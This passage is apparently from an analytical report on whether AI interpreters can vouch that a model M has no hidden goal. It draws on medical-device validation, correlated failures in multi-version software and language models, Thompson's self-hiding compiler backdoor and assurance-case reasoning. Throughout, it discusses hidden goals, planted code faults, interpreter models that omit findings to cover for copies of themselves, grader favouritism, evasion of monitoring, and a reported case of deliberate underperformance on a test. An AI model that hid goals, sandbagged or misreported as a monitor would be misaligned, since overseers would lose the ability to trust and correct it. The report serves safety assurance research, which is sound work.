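The top row resembles Drug A and the middle row resembles Drug B, but Drug B's second check is better because measuring the liquid in a vial directly tests what the AI estimated from an image. Engineers who review M's code look for the faults directly, but they miss some and see only what M has written so far. If the company had instead asked whether M has a hidden goal, the code review would provide little evidence either way, and the interpreter's influence would stay high even with the review.

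The FDA lets companies define their own factors and levels of rigour for the fourth step. For the interpreter, they might look like this:

| Factor | Low rigour | Medium rigour | High rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models with a planted goal | One | Several | Enough for a narrow confidence interval |
| Origin of the goal | Blatant examples in a separate stage of training | Several planting methods | Planting within normal training, plus natural cases |
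| Test models without the goal | None | A few | As many as have the goal |
| Who knows the answers | The interpreter's developers | Another team at the company | Only an outside reviewer |

If the clean result will replace human review, the company should aim for the right-hand column. It should also agree on a pass mark with the reviewer before the tests begin.

### What could the company compare the interpreter with?

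Validation requires comparing the model with something outside it, which NASA calls a *referent*. The referent can be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation. The real system, M, can't serve as the referent here because nobody knows whether it has a hidden goal. The equivalent of a more detailed simulation would be a slower and more thorough interpreter, but that interpreter's accuracy would be just as uncertain.

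That leaves similar systems, such as copies of M in which researchers have planted a goal. NASA notes that it then matters how closely the similar system resembles the real one. The FDA also asks companies to report how well the method that produced their test answers performs. This matters even for planted goals, since training may fail to instil them.

Misbehaviour that nobody planted, and that people discovered by other means, would be a closer match. Suppose that version 2 of M once disabled a test and tried to conceal it, and an engineer noticed from the file history. The company could give the interpreter activations from just before the attempt, mixed with activations from ordinary sessions, and see whether it picks out the right ones. But there would probably be few such cases, and because people caught all of them, a high detection rate might not carry over to misbehaviour that M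 hides well.

The company can also compare the interpreter's predictions about interventions with what happens in M itself. But this tests whether the interpreter's explanations are right about the states it examined, not whether it would find a goal.

### Is a substitute good enough?

The main weakness in applying these frameworks to interpretability is that they were written for models that people can compare with physical measurements. The FDA acknowledges that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation by well-controlled bench tests. Engineers can load an implant until it cracks and compare the result with the simulation, but nobody can measure M's goals directly, and auditing games are only a substitute for that measurement.

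A defender of auditing games could reply that medicine also relies on substitutes. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan by absorbing energy from the scanner's radio waves. Checking a simulation of the resulting tissue damage against patient data would be very difficult, so manufacturers can check it with bench tests instead. The FDA also recognises comparisons with animals as evidence. In 2023 it broadened the approach of V&V 40, partly because companies have so many ways to validate a model. It expects an open argument that the chosen evidence is adequate for the context of use.

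This is a good reply to anyone who rejects auditing games merely because they are substitutes, but the argument for relevance is much stronger in the MRI case. Radio waves heat metal by the same physics on the bench as in the body, so engineers know which properties of the body their test has to reproduce. The theory is weaker for animal tests, but researchers have tested many drugs on animals and then on people, and the failures have shown them where animal results are misleading.

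Auditing games lack both a theory of what a planted goal must have in common with an accidental one and a collection of confirmed accidental goals to compare with. The limited evidence so far is discouraging, since an investigator found planted quirks much less often when researchers had worked them into a normal stage of training.

It is also hard to say how far a test result extends. NASA defines the *domain of validation* as the region of inputs in which a model's results compare favourably with the referent. Engineers can describe that region for an implant by size, material and load, and can tell when a new design falls outside it. Researchers don't yet know which properties of a hidden goal would describe the corresponding region for an interpreter, so the company can't tell whether a goal M acquired by accident would lie just outside the tested region or far from it.

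The FDA lists five possible responses when a model's credibility is too low for its risk: add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that limit the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. More tests with the same kinds of planted goals wouldn't make the detection rate more relevant to M. Until better comparison data exist, the company's most realistic options are to keep the human review or to use the interpreter only for raising alarms.

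## Do several AI interpreters give more assurance than one?

If M's interpreter misses too many hidden goals, the company could add a second one and call the result clean only if neither reports a problem. Suppose each interpreter misses 18% of hidden goals. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 3% of hidden goals (0.18 × 0.18). Experience with ordinary software and with language models suggests that a second interpreter usually helps, but much less than it would if the misses were independent.

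### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and, if they disagree, usually uses the majority's output. Claims that this method gives very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

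Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a defensive missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on one million random cases, and the researchers compared its output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

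Programs from different universities failed together too, so contact between the students can't explain the result. Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove slips that only one programmer made but leave misconceptions that many share.

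Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. His own group had written six programs and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that his group had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults could not replace such a test, they argued, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had made both programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had since tested 20 programs and reached the same conclusion. On the narrow question of independence, Knight and Leveson had the better evidence.

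In their experiment, extra versions helped on average, and they never claimed otherwise. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

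Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Their argument applies equally well to interpreters. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen interpreter misses the hidden goal in case x, and let m be the average of t(x) over all cases. If the company picks two interpreters separately at random, the chance that both miss the goal in a given case x is t(x)². The chance that both miss in a randomly chosen case is the average of t(x)² over all cases:

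P(both miss) = E[t(x)²] = m² + Var(t)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance, Var(t) = E[t²] − m². Independence would give m² alone. Variance is positive whenever some goals are harder to find than others, so in those cases assuming independence makes the pair look better than it is.

Suppose one case in ten is hard:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Chance that one interpreter misses | Chance that both miss |
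|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Easy | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If the two interpreters' misses were independent, both would miss the goal in 0.032 of cases. The true figure is 0.09, and the difference of 0.058 is the variance in the probability of a miss across cases. Adding the second interpreter therefore halves the misses, when the company might have expected it to remove more than four-fifths of them. A miss by one interpreter raises the probability that the case is hard from 10% to 50%, so the other interpreter also misses the goal half the time.

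Adding more interpreters of the same kind gives little extra assurance. Five would all miss the goal in 5.9% of cases, and ten would all miss it in 3.5%. Even the rate for ten is higher than the rate expected for two interpreters if their misses were independent.

### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. If interpreters of type A miss the goal in case x with probability t_A(x), and those of type B with probability t_B(x), then

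P(both miss) = m_A × m_B + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. Suppose B has the same miss rates as A in the example, but a different tenth of the cases is hard for B. The pair then misses 2.6% of goals, compared with 3.2% if their misses were independent.

A company can't assume it has such a pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They warned that a method can be different but too weak to help. For example, if B missed 60% of goals regardless of the case, its covariance with A would be zero, but A and B together would miss 10.8% of goals, more than the 9% that two interpreters of type A would miss.

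### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Two large studies in 2025 found that they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
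| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

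Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two models agree beyond chance, where chance is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them, for a κ of 0. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that κ rises as models become more capable.

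They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and some of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. This is worrying for interpretability because activation oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the target model.

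Neither study measured how much assurance a panel of models provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did so with nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

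*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the follow-up closest to interpretability. It compares 15 open models' written verdicts on true and false claims with the verdicts of linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a verdict from a model's activations. Two models' written verdicts were both wrong on 13.3% of the false claims, and two models' probes were both wrong on 9.1%. The probes did better only because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25), so looking inside the models did not make the checks more independent.

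Using models from different families also helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. Each probe in this experiment read its own model, whereas two interpreters of M would both read M, so they may well share more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The company could question its interpreters about M in the same way. But if M is looking for somewhere to plant a fault and both interpreters consistently say it is looking for errors, neither contradicts itself, so the check would miss their shared error.

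### What two interpreters of M might share

Two interpreters with different names could still have a great deal in common:

- **Training data.** Both may have learned from texts in which AI systems announce their bad intentions, and so overlook a plan that M never puts in those terms.
- **A base model.** If both start as copies of M, they may lack the same concepts. They may also have M's hidden goal, which raises the separate problem of AI systems that cooperate on purpose.
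- **Tools.** If both read the same layer, neither can report a goal that shows only in another.
- **An idea of what to look for.** If the company tells both to look for attempts to escape or gain power, neither may pay attention to small faults in training code.

The last of these is like a mistake in a specification, which N-version programming can't catch because every team works from the same document. It is also easy to overlook, since a company could buy interpreters from two suppliers and give both the same instructions.

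AuditBench provides some evidence that different methods can find different things. Sheshadri and colleagues compared an investigator that could only chat with the target with one that could also read transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing program:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri transcripts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to Users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
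| Animal Welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The transcripts lowered the overall success rate slightly, so a company that looked only at the average would have dropped them. Sheshadri and colleagues think that Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns of conversation, but that its standard instructions cover too narrow a range of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Results for white-box tools were also uneven. Activation oracles and one form of steering each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

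The table gives an estimate of how a mixed pair would perform, if the two behaviours are equally common and runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently. Two chat investigators would both miss the behaviour 27% of the time, two investigators with Petri transcripts 15.4%, and one of each 14.5%. If the two methods' misses were also independent across behaviours, the mixed pair's figure would be 15.6%, so the covariance is slightly negative, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. However, the methods differed unusually much on these two behaviours, and the mixed pair's advantage over two investigators with Petri transcripts is only 0.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the investigator in every run, so any blind spot of that model would affect both methods.

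### How to argue for diversity

In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews, such as scanning training environments for incentives to seek power. Ideally, people would also verify the AI's judgements. Its reasons were that a single system might miss something important and that AI systems might collude. METR added that a prompt that triggers misalignment in one copy of Claude might also trigger it in the copies monitoring it.

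This is good advice, but following it doesn't justify much more confidence in a safety case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against assuming that models are independent because they have different names or providers. It also shows that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error that all the judges share from their scores alone, because it causes no disagreement. A company that reports "both interpreters agreed in 99% of sessions" has therefore given the reviewer very little reason to believe that the interpreters were right.

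Civil aviation has a sensible rule for claims of this kind. According to Littlewood and colleagues, its guidelines let a company claim credit for diverse software only if it demonstrates the specific benefit. Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, but their certification did not depend on it.

For M, the company would have to run both interpreters on the same test models with planted goals and count the goals that both missed. Until then, it should claim no more for the pair than for the better interpreter alone, because the joint miss rate can't be higher than the better interpreter's own miss rate. In the example, that means claiming a miss rate of 18%, not 3%. If the company then tested 100 models and both interpreters missed the same nine goals, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate would run from about 4% to 16%. That interval excludes the 3% expected if the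 interpreters' misses were independent, but its upper end is only slightly below the 18% for the better interpreter alone.

This kind of test can't demonstrate very low joint miss rates. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

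The company should also examine what the goals that both interpreters missed have in common. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. For instance, if both interpreters miss goals that appear only in late layers, one of them should read those layers.

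Testing with planted goals may make a pair of interpreters look better than it is. Suppose that half of the goals models acquire by accident are hard to find, compared with one in ten planted goals. A single interpreter's miss rate then rises from 18% to 50% and the pair's from 9% to 41%, so the second interpreter removes less than a fifth of the misses instead of half. The benefit of a second interpreter is therefore even less certain than the accuracy of one to carry over from tests to real use.

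Human review of M's code is a better second check because it uses different evidence, but engineers may miss the same faults as the interpreter. M's faults look like ordinary mistakes, which could make them hard to recognise both for an engineer and for an interpreter that reads M's state as routine debugging. The company can test this by giving its engineers the planted faults that the interpreter missed and counting how many they catch.

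## Who vouches for the interpreter if it may be misaligned itself?

An interpreter can overlook a fault by accident, as an engineer can, but it might also recognise the fault and leave it out of its report. The interpreter is a trained AI model, and often starts as a copy of M, the model it examines, so whatever gave M a hidden goal could have given the interpreter one too. The company could have a third model examine the interpreter, but somebody would then have to examine the third model. An interpreter much simpler than M would be less likely to deceive, but may not understand M well enough to notice its faults.

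Reliability tests alone can't end this regress, because a deceptive interpreter might report honestly whenever it recognised a test. Programmers have known about a similar regress since 1974 and eventually found a way to end it that doesn't require a fully trusted program.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer runs and people can hardly read. Programmers often write a language's compiler in that same language, so the old version of the compiler translates the source code of the new one. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how this lets an executable contain something that its source code does not.

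Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v in the language C, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. A programmer first has to write the number 11 into the compiler's source code. Once that version is running, the source code can define \v as \v, because the running compiler already contains the number. Every later compiler gets the number from the compiler that compiled it, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

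Thompson then hid a back door in the same way. One change made the compiler add a secret password to the Unix login program, so Thompson could log in as any user. Another made the compiler add both changes to itself whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong, and recompiling them would put the back door in again.

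Wheeler's dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. The demonstration also corrupted the disassembler, the tool people would have used to inspect the executable and the closest counterpart to M's interpreter. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not "totally create yourself", a standard that no developer of a neural network can meet.

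### How a partly trusted compiler can help

Wheeler's answer is a test called diverse double-compiling. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler A is supposed to produce an exact copy of itself when it translates its own source code s. The test uses a second compiler, T, from a different origin:

1. T translates s into a new compiler, B. B probably looks very different from A, because T has its own way of writing executables, but B should do the same things as A.
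2. B translates s again and produces C.
3. A trusted program compares C with A, bit for bit.

If s describes A accurately, then A and B must give the same output for the same input, so C is identical to A. If A contains a hidden change, C will differ from A, because A never runs during these steps and can't pass the change on. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately tampered with.

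T can be slow, lack most useful features, and even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this one translation. Wheeler uses T to check A rather than to replace it, because an attacker then has to corrupt both instead of only T.

M's company can't copy this procedure. Two honest interpreters will describe the same activation in different words, so a bit-for-bit comparison is useless. Wheeler's test also shows only that the executable matches the source code, and people must then read that code to check for malicious instructions. M's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program, and reading those would not reveal what M learned.

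The principle is still useful because it doesn't require full trust in the second check, only that the check not share the particular fault that would hide the problem. For instance, the company could build one interpreter from M and another from an older model, then look for sessions that the two describe in incompatible ways. But Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that an old version of the same compiler is a weaker check than an unrelated compiler, because someone may have corrupted an ancestor that the old and current versions share. An interpreter built on another developer's model would be more independent.

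Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together doesn't undermine this, because the finding is about accidental errors. Two unrelated compilers may well misread the same difficult part of a specification, but they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying back door by accident. This argument is convincing for compilers but weaker for AI models, because a model can develop a hidden goal without an attacker planting it. If certain kinds of training tend to make models resist replacement, two developers who use such training could each end up with a model that does so, without any contact.

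### Error, bias and deliberate misreporting

The evidence a company needs depends on why the interpreter might give a false report. Tests with planted behaviours mostly measure unintentional mistakes. An interpreter that makes only unintentional mistakes has no motive to miss more on M than on a test model, so its miss rate on the test models should predict its miss rate on M to the extent that they resemble M.

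An interpreter's bias depends on whose work it is judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for this in AI models that grade transcripts. The transcripts showed a weak model carrying out tasks, sometimes doing something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The researchers labelled each transcript as written by either Claude or another company's model, and asked the graders to score how safe the behaviour was. The actual writer was never one of the models under test, so any difference in scores came from the label.

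Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed Claude had written the transcript, especially when reminded that it was Claude itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference in scores was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero.

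These biases are small in the stronger models, but they concern only the label. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that a grader may favour a model that reasons as it does, and this test could not detect that because the same kind of model wrote every transcript. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges score similar models higher, which suggests that the effect is real. An average can also hide rare but serious leniency. A grader that scored 98% of transcripts honestly and raised the other 2% by the full ten points would show an average bias of 0.2.

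A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is more closely related to its target than most graders are. Anthropic starts both halves of the NLA as copies of the target, so both start with any hidden goal the target has. Training changes them but puts only weak pressure on the descriptions to be true.

The auditing game offers some reassurance. The researchers had trained the target to conceal its motive, and if they followed the usual procedure, the NLA started as a copy of that target. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the motive anyway, so a habit of concealing something in conversation may not carry over to describing activations. But the target learned this habit from training on conversations, and a model protecting a goal of its own might conceal it in other settings too.

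Deliberate misreporting is the hardest of the three to test, because it may occur only when the interpreter believes that the report matters and that nobody will catch it. METR discusses Anthropic's attempt to provoke it in a small number of simulated scenarios, where Claude Opus 4.6 acted as a monitor and could overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 could tell such scenarios were artificial. The result is some evidence against crude favouritism between copies, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would cover for its copies only in real use.

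### How much AI already checks AI

Developers already rely on AI for much more than grading. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

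Anthropic did not consider it a significant risk that Opus 4.6 might interfere with its own evaluation, for two reasons. Models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. That is a fair objection to the second reason, since Anthropic might have found no evidence because the model had interfered. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, though, because Anthropic also monitored early use of the model and had outsiders test it. The first reason doesn't depend on help from Opus 4.6, but it depends partly on Anthropic's conclusions about earlier models.

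Anthropic also had an AI scan Opus 4.6's training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, so people did a basic check that these looked no more worrying than the rest. METR said this check had substantially reduced its uncertainty. The failure was easy to handle because the missing results were visible. If the AI had wrongly called an environment harmless, nothing would have prompted anyone to check it.

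The same weakness affected a check on Mythos Preview. To find out whether it had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then reviewed the 20 that Sonnet 4.6 had flagged and found one that resembled deliberate underperformance. In that transcript, Mythos Preview had obtained the correct answers unfairly and submitted a slightly worse result to look less suspicious. The review could catch false alarms, but it could not reveal anything Sonnet 4.6 had missed in the other 980 transcripts.

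One commentator complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the card came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic has since extended the practice, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Such reviews can catch mistakes, but another critic argues in *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* that agreement among models of one family may reflect only their shared assumptions.

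### Four ways to stop the regress

A company could use an interpreter that is too weak to scheme. Even if such a model were misaligned, it couldn't carry out a deception that required planning, recognising tests and staying consistent. The company would then only need to argue that the model lacks these abilities. On this basis, a small, older model could label many components cheaply.

The interpreter has to be strong enough to understand M but demonstrably too weak to deceive anyone, and there may be no such model. Weakness is also hard to prove. To argue that Opus 4.6 lacked certain abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them at first called this likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR considered the survey unreliable and had preliminary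 results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even without written reasoning. METR also thought that people could still design tests to put an upper limit on what current models can do, so arguing that the interpreter is too weak to deceive may work for a much older model. But a weak model could still be biased, since the small Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that clearly favoured Claude.

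People don't need to know the interpreter's motives when they can check its outputs, such as predictions about interventions. These checks protect the company against false accusations and invented explanations, but not against omissions. People have no comparable way to check a finding of "no hidden goal", so a deceptive interpreter could pass every check by making only true statements and not mentioning a hidden goal it had found.

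Wheeler's test suggests another option, which is to narrow the interpreter's task so that it has little opportunity to deceive. T only has to translate one program correctly. Similarly, an interpreter could receive one activation at a time, with a fixed question, no tools, no memory and no information about which model the activation came from. A standard NLA already works much like this. To protect M, the interpreter would have to recognise from a single activation that something important was at stake, and give misleading answers consistent with thousands of other answers it could not see.

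However, the activations that matter most probably also reveal the most to the interpreter. If one of them contains M's plan to sabotage version 4, the interpreter may learn from it what to hide. Somebody also has to read thousands of narrow descriptions and decide whether together they show a hidden goal. If another AI does that, it has the broad task that the company was trying to avoid. People could do it for a few hundred activations, but not for all of the 5,000 sessions.

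Finally, the company could build a chain of trust. People would examine a small model as thoroughly as they could, use it to examine a slightly stronger one, and continue until they reached a model strong enough to examine M. No model would have to judge a much more capable one. Anthropic has already done something similar informally. Opus 4.5 graded tests of Opus 4.6, which later graded tests of Mythos Preview.

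Those steps may not have been small enough. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most of its earlier releases. But smaller steps make the chain longer, and the chain fails if any step fails.

The strongest objection comes from Thompson's compiler. Once one link in the chain of approvals is bad, it can approve a bad successor, and every later approval is worthless, however careful the rest of the process is. Wheeler describes a related attack in which malicious code is added to the source of version 2 and removed in version 3. If the compiled version 2 is used to compile version 3, the malicious code can survive in the new executable, and anyone who reads only the first and last versions of the source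 will miss it. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the outside check at every release, or at least periodically.

M's company could do the same with each new version of M. An older model from another developer could run its own experiments on the same sessions, and people could read every session on which it disagreed with the company's interpreter, along with a random sample of the rest. The interpreter could then conceal M's plan only if the other model missed it too, which would make deliberate misreporting riskier. But an older model would probably miss a lot by accident, so a clean result wouldn't be much stronger evidence against a well-hidden goal.

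## How does a safety case record and answer doubts about a machine's reasoning?

The company can reduce most of the doubts about M's interpreter but can remove only a few. Assurance engineers have developed ways to record such doubts in the safety case, so that a reviewer can see which are answered and which are still open. These methods draw on philosophical work on when new information should make people give up a conclusion.

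### Two kinds of defeater

Someone who has seen only white swans can reasonably conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan, they must drop that conclusion, even though the earlier swans really were white. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls the black swan a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to believe the conclusion is false.

An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, and then a reliable friend tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You still believe that Herbert said it, and it may be true, but the fact that he said it is no longer a reason to believe it.

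If an engineer discovers that M deliberately introduced a fault and hid it, the discovery rebuts the claim that M has no hidden goal. A test showing that the interpreter misses nine out of ten planted goals undercuts the step from the clean result to that claim. M may still be harmless, but the reviewer knows little more than she did before the examination. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the company can't repair the argument by pointing out that nobody has shown M to have a hidden goal.

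Pollock also thinks that if two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no further information, you should believe neither of them. Likewise, if two equally reliable interpreters disagree about M, the company can't rely on either report and has to find other support for its claim.

### Arguing by removing doubts

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) build an argument entirely out of doubts and their answers, an approach now called eliminative argumentation. In their view, a successful test counts only once somebody has said which reason for doubt it removes.

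Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose keypad markings must be unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities. Goodenough and colleagues write out the rule that the argument relies on: if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous. They then raise two doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, which would undermine the evidence, or the review process may have been deficient, which would undercut the rule. They answer the second doubt with evidence that the review followed accepted practice. M's company cannot give an equivalent answer, because there is not yet an accepted practice for examining a model's activations.

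The keypad argument also cites logs in which no user made an error. Goodenough and colleagues leave open two doubts about these logs, that the users were atypical and that the conditions were atypical. They have removed four of the six doubts about the keypad markings, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". This isn't a probability, and they care more about the two remaining doubts than about the total. The count also can't include doubts that nobody has thought of.

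### Keeping confidence separate

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting a safety case in two. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives reasons to believe the safety argument. Each of its parts addresses one inference, piece of evidence or item of context (such as a list of hazards) in the safety argument. For each of these, the confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for accepting it, that the remaining gaps in knowledge have been identified, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern.

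The safety argument for M would contain one short step, from the clean result to the absence of a hidden goal. The confidence argument for that step would contain everything about the interpreter's training, test results and known misses. Separating the two makes it easy to see that the company would have far more to explain about the interpreter than about M. But an executive who read only the safety argument would miss nearly everything that could be wrong with it.

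Hawkins and colleagues also use gaps to guide the search for counter-evidence. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the reviewer should ask how likely an analysis would be to find one. If the interpreter never read M's later layers, the reviewer can ask how likely a goal would be to show up there.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the logic of the case. Every step needs a written justification, called a warrant. Anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the case. Barrett and colleagues, whose proposal on understanding builds on Assurance 2.0, treat a decision-maker's unease as a way to discover defeaters.

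*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* explains that the part of the case a doubt challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The case stays open until somebody investigates. If the doubt proves correct, the developers have to change the argument or the system, unless they can justify accepting the flaw as an insignificant residual risk. If the doubt is mistaken, they record the reasons and keep them with the doubt as commentary.

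The software only tracks which doubts are open, so people still have to judge the answers. The report warns against answers that merely deny the doubt. If a reviewer writes "the interpreter may have missed the goal" and the company replies "the interpreter did not miss the goal", the reply does not advance the argument.

### Eight doubts about one step

The most important step for M is "the interpreter reports no hidden goal, therefore there is none". Its warrant is that the interpreter would have reported a hidden goal if M had one. In the table, doubts about evidence begin with "But" and all other doubts begin with "Unless", following the convention of Goodenough and colleagues. The first row assumes that an engineer has found a suspicious fault in M's code.

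| Defeater | Kind | What would resolve it | What would only reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unless M planted the suspicious fault on purpose | Rebutting | Proof of an innocent cause, such as a wrong instruction | Similar mistakes by M in code that doesn't matter | Nothing, if the cause is clear |
| But the interpreter examined other weights than those in use | Undermining | Matching fingerprints and a rerun | A note of which version the company sent | Nothing, until the weights change |
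| But the interpreter's descriptions are wrong | Undermining | A check of every description, which nobody can do | Interventions that the reviewer chooses | Errors in states that nobody tested |
| Unless the goal shows only in sessions, layers or tokens that the interpreter skipped | Undercutting | An examination of everything M will ever do | More layers, and more sessions with training code | Rare opportunities for sabotage |
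| Unless the interpreter misses goals of this kind | Undercutting | A known miss rate for goals that arise by accident | Blind tests with planted goals | The difference between planted and accidental goals |
| Unless the interpreter saw the goal and left it out | Undercutting | Proof that the interpreter is honest | A second examination by another developer's model | Omissions that both models would make |
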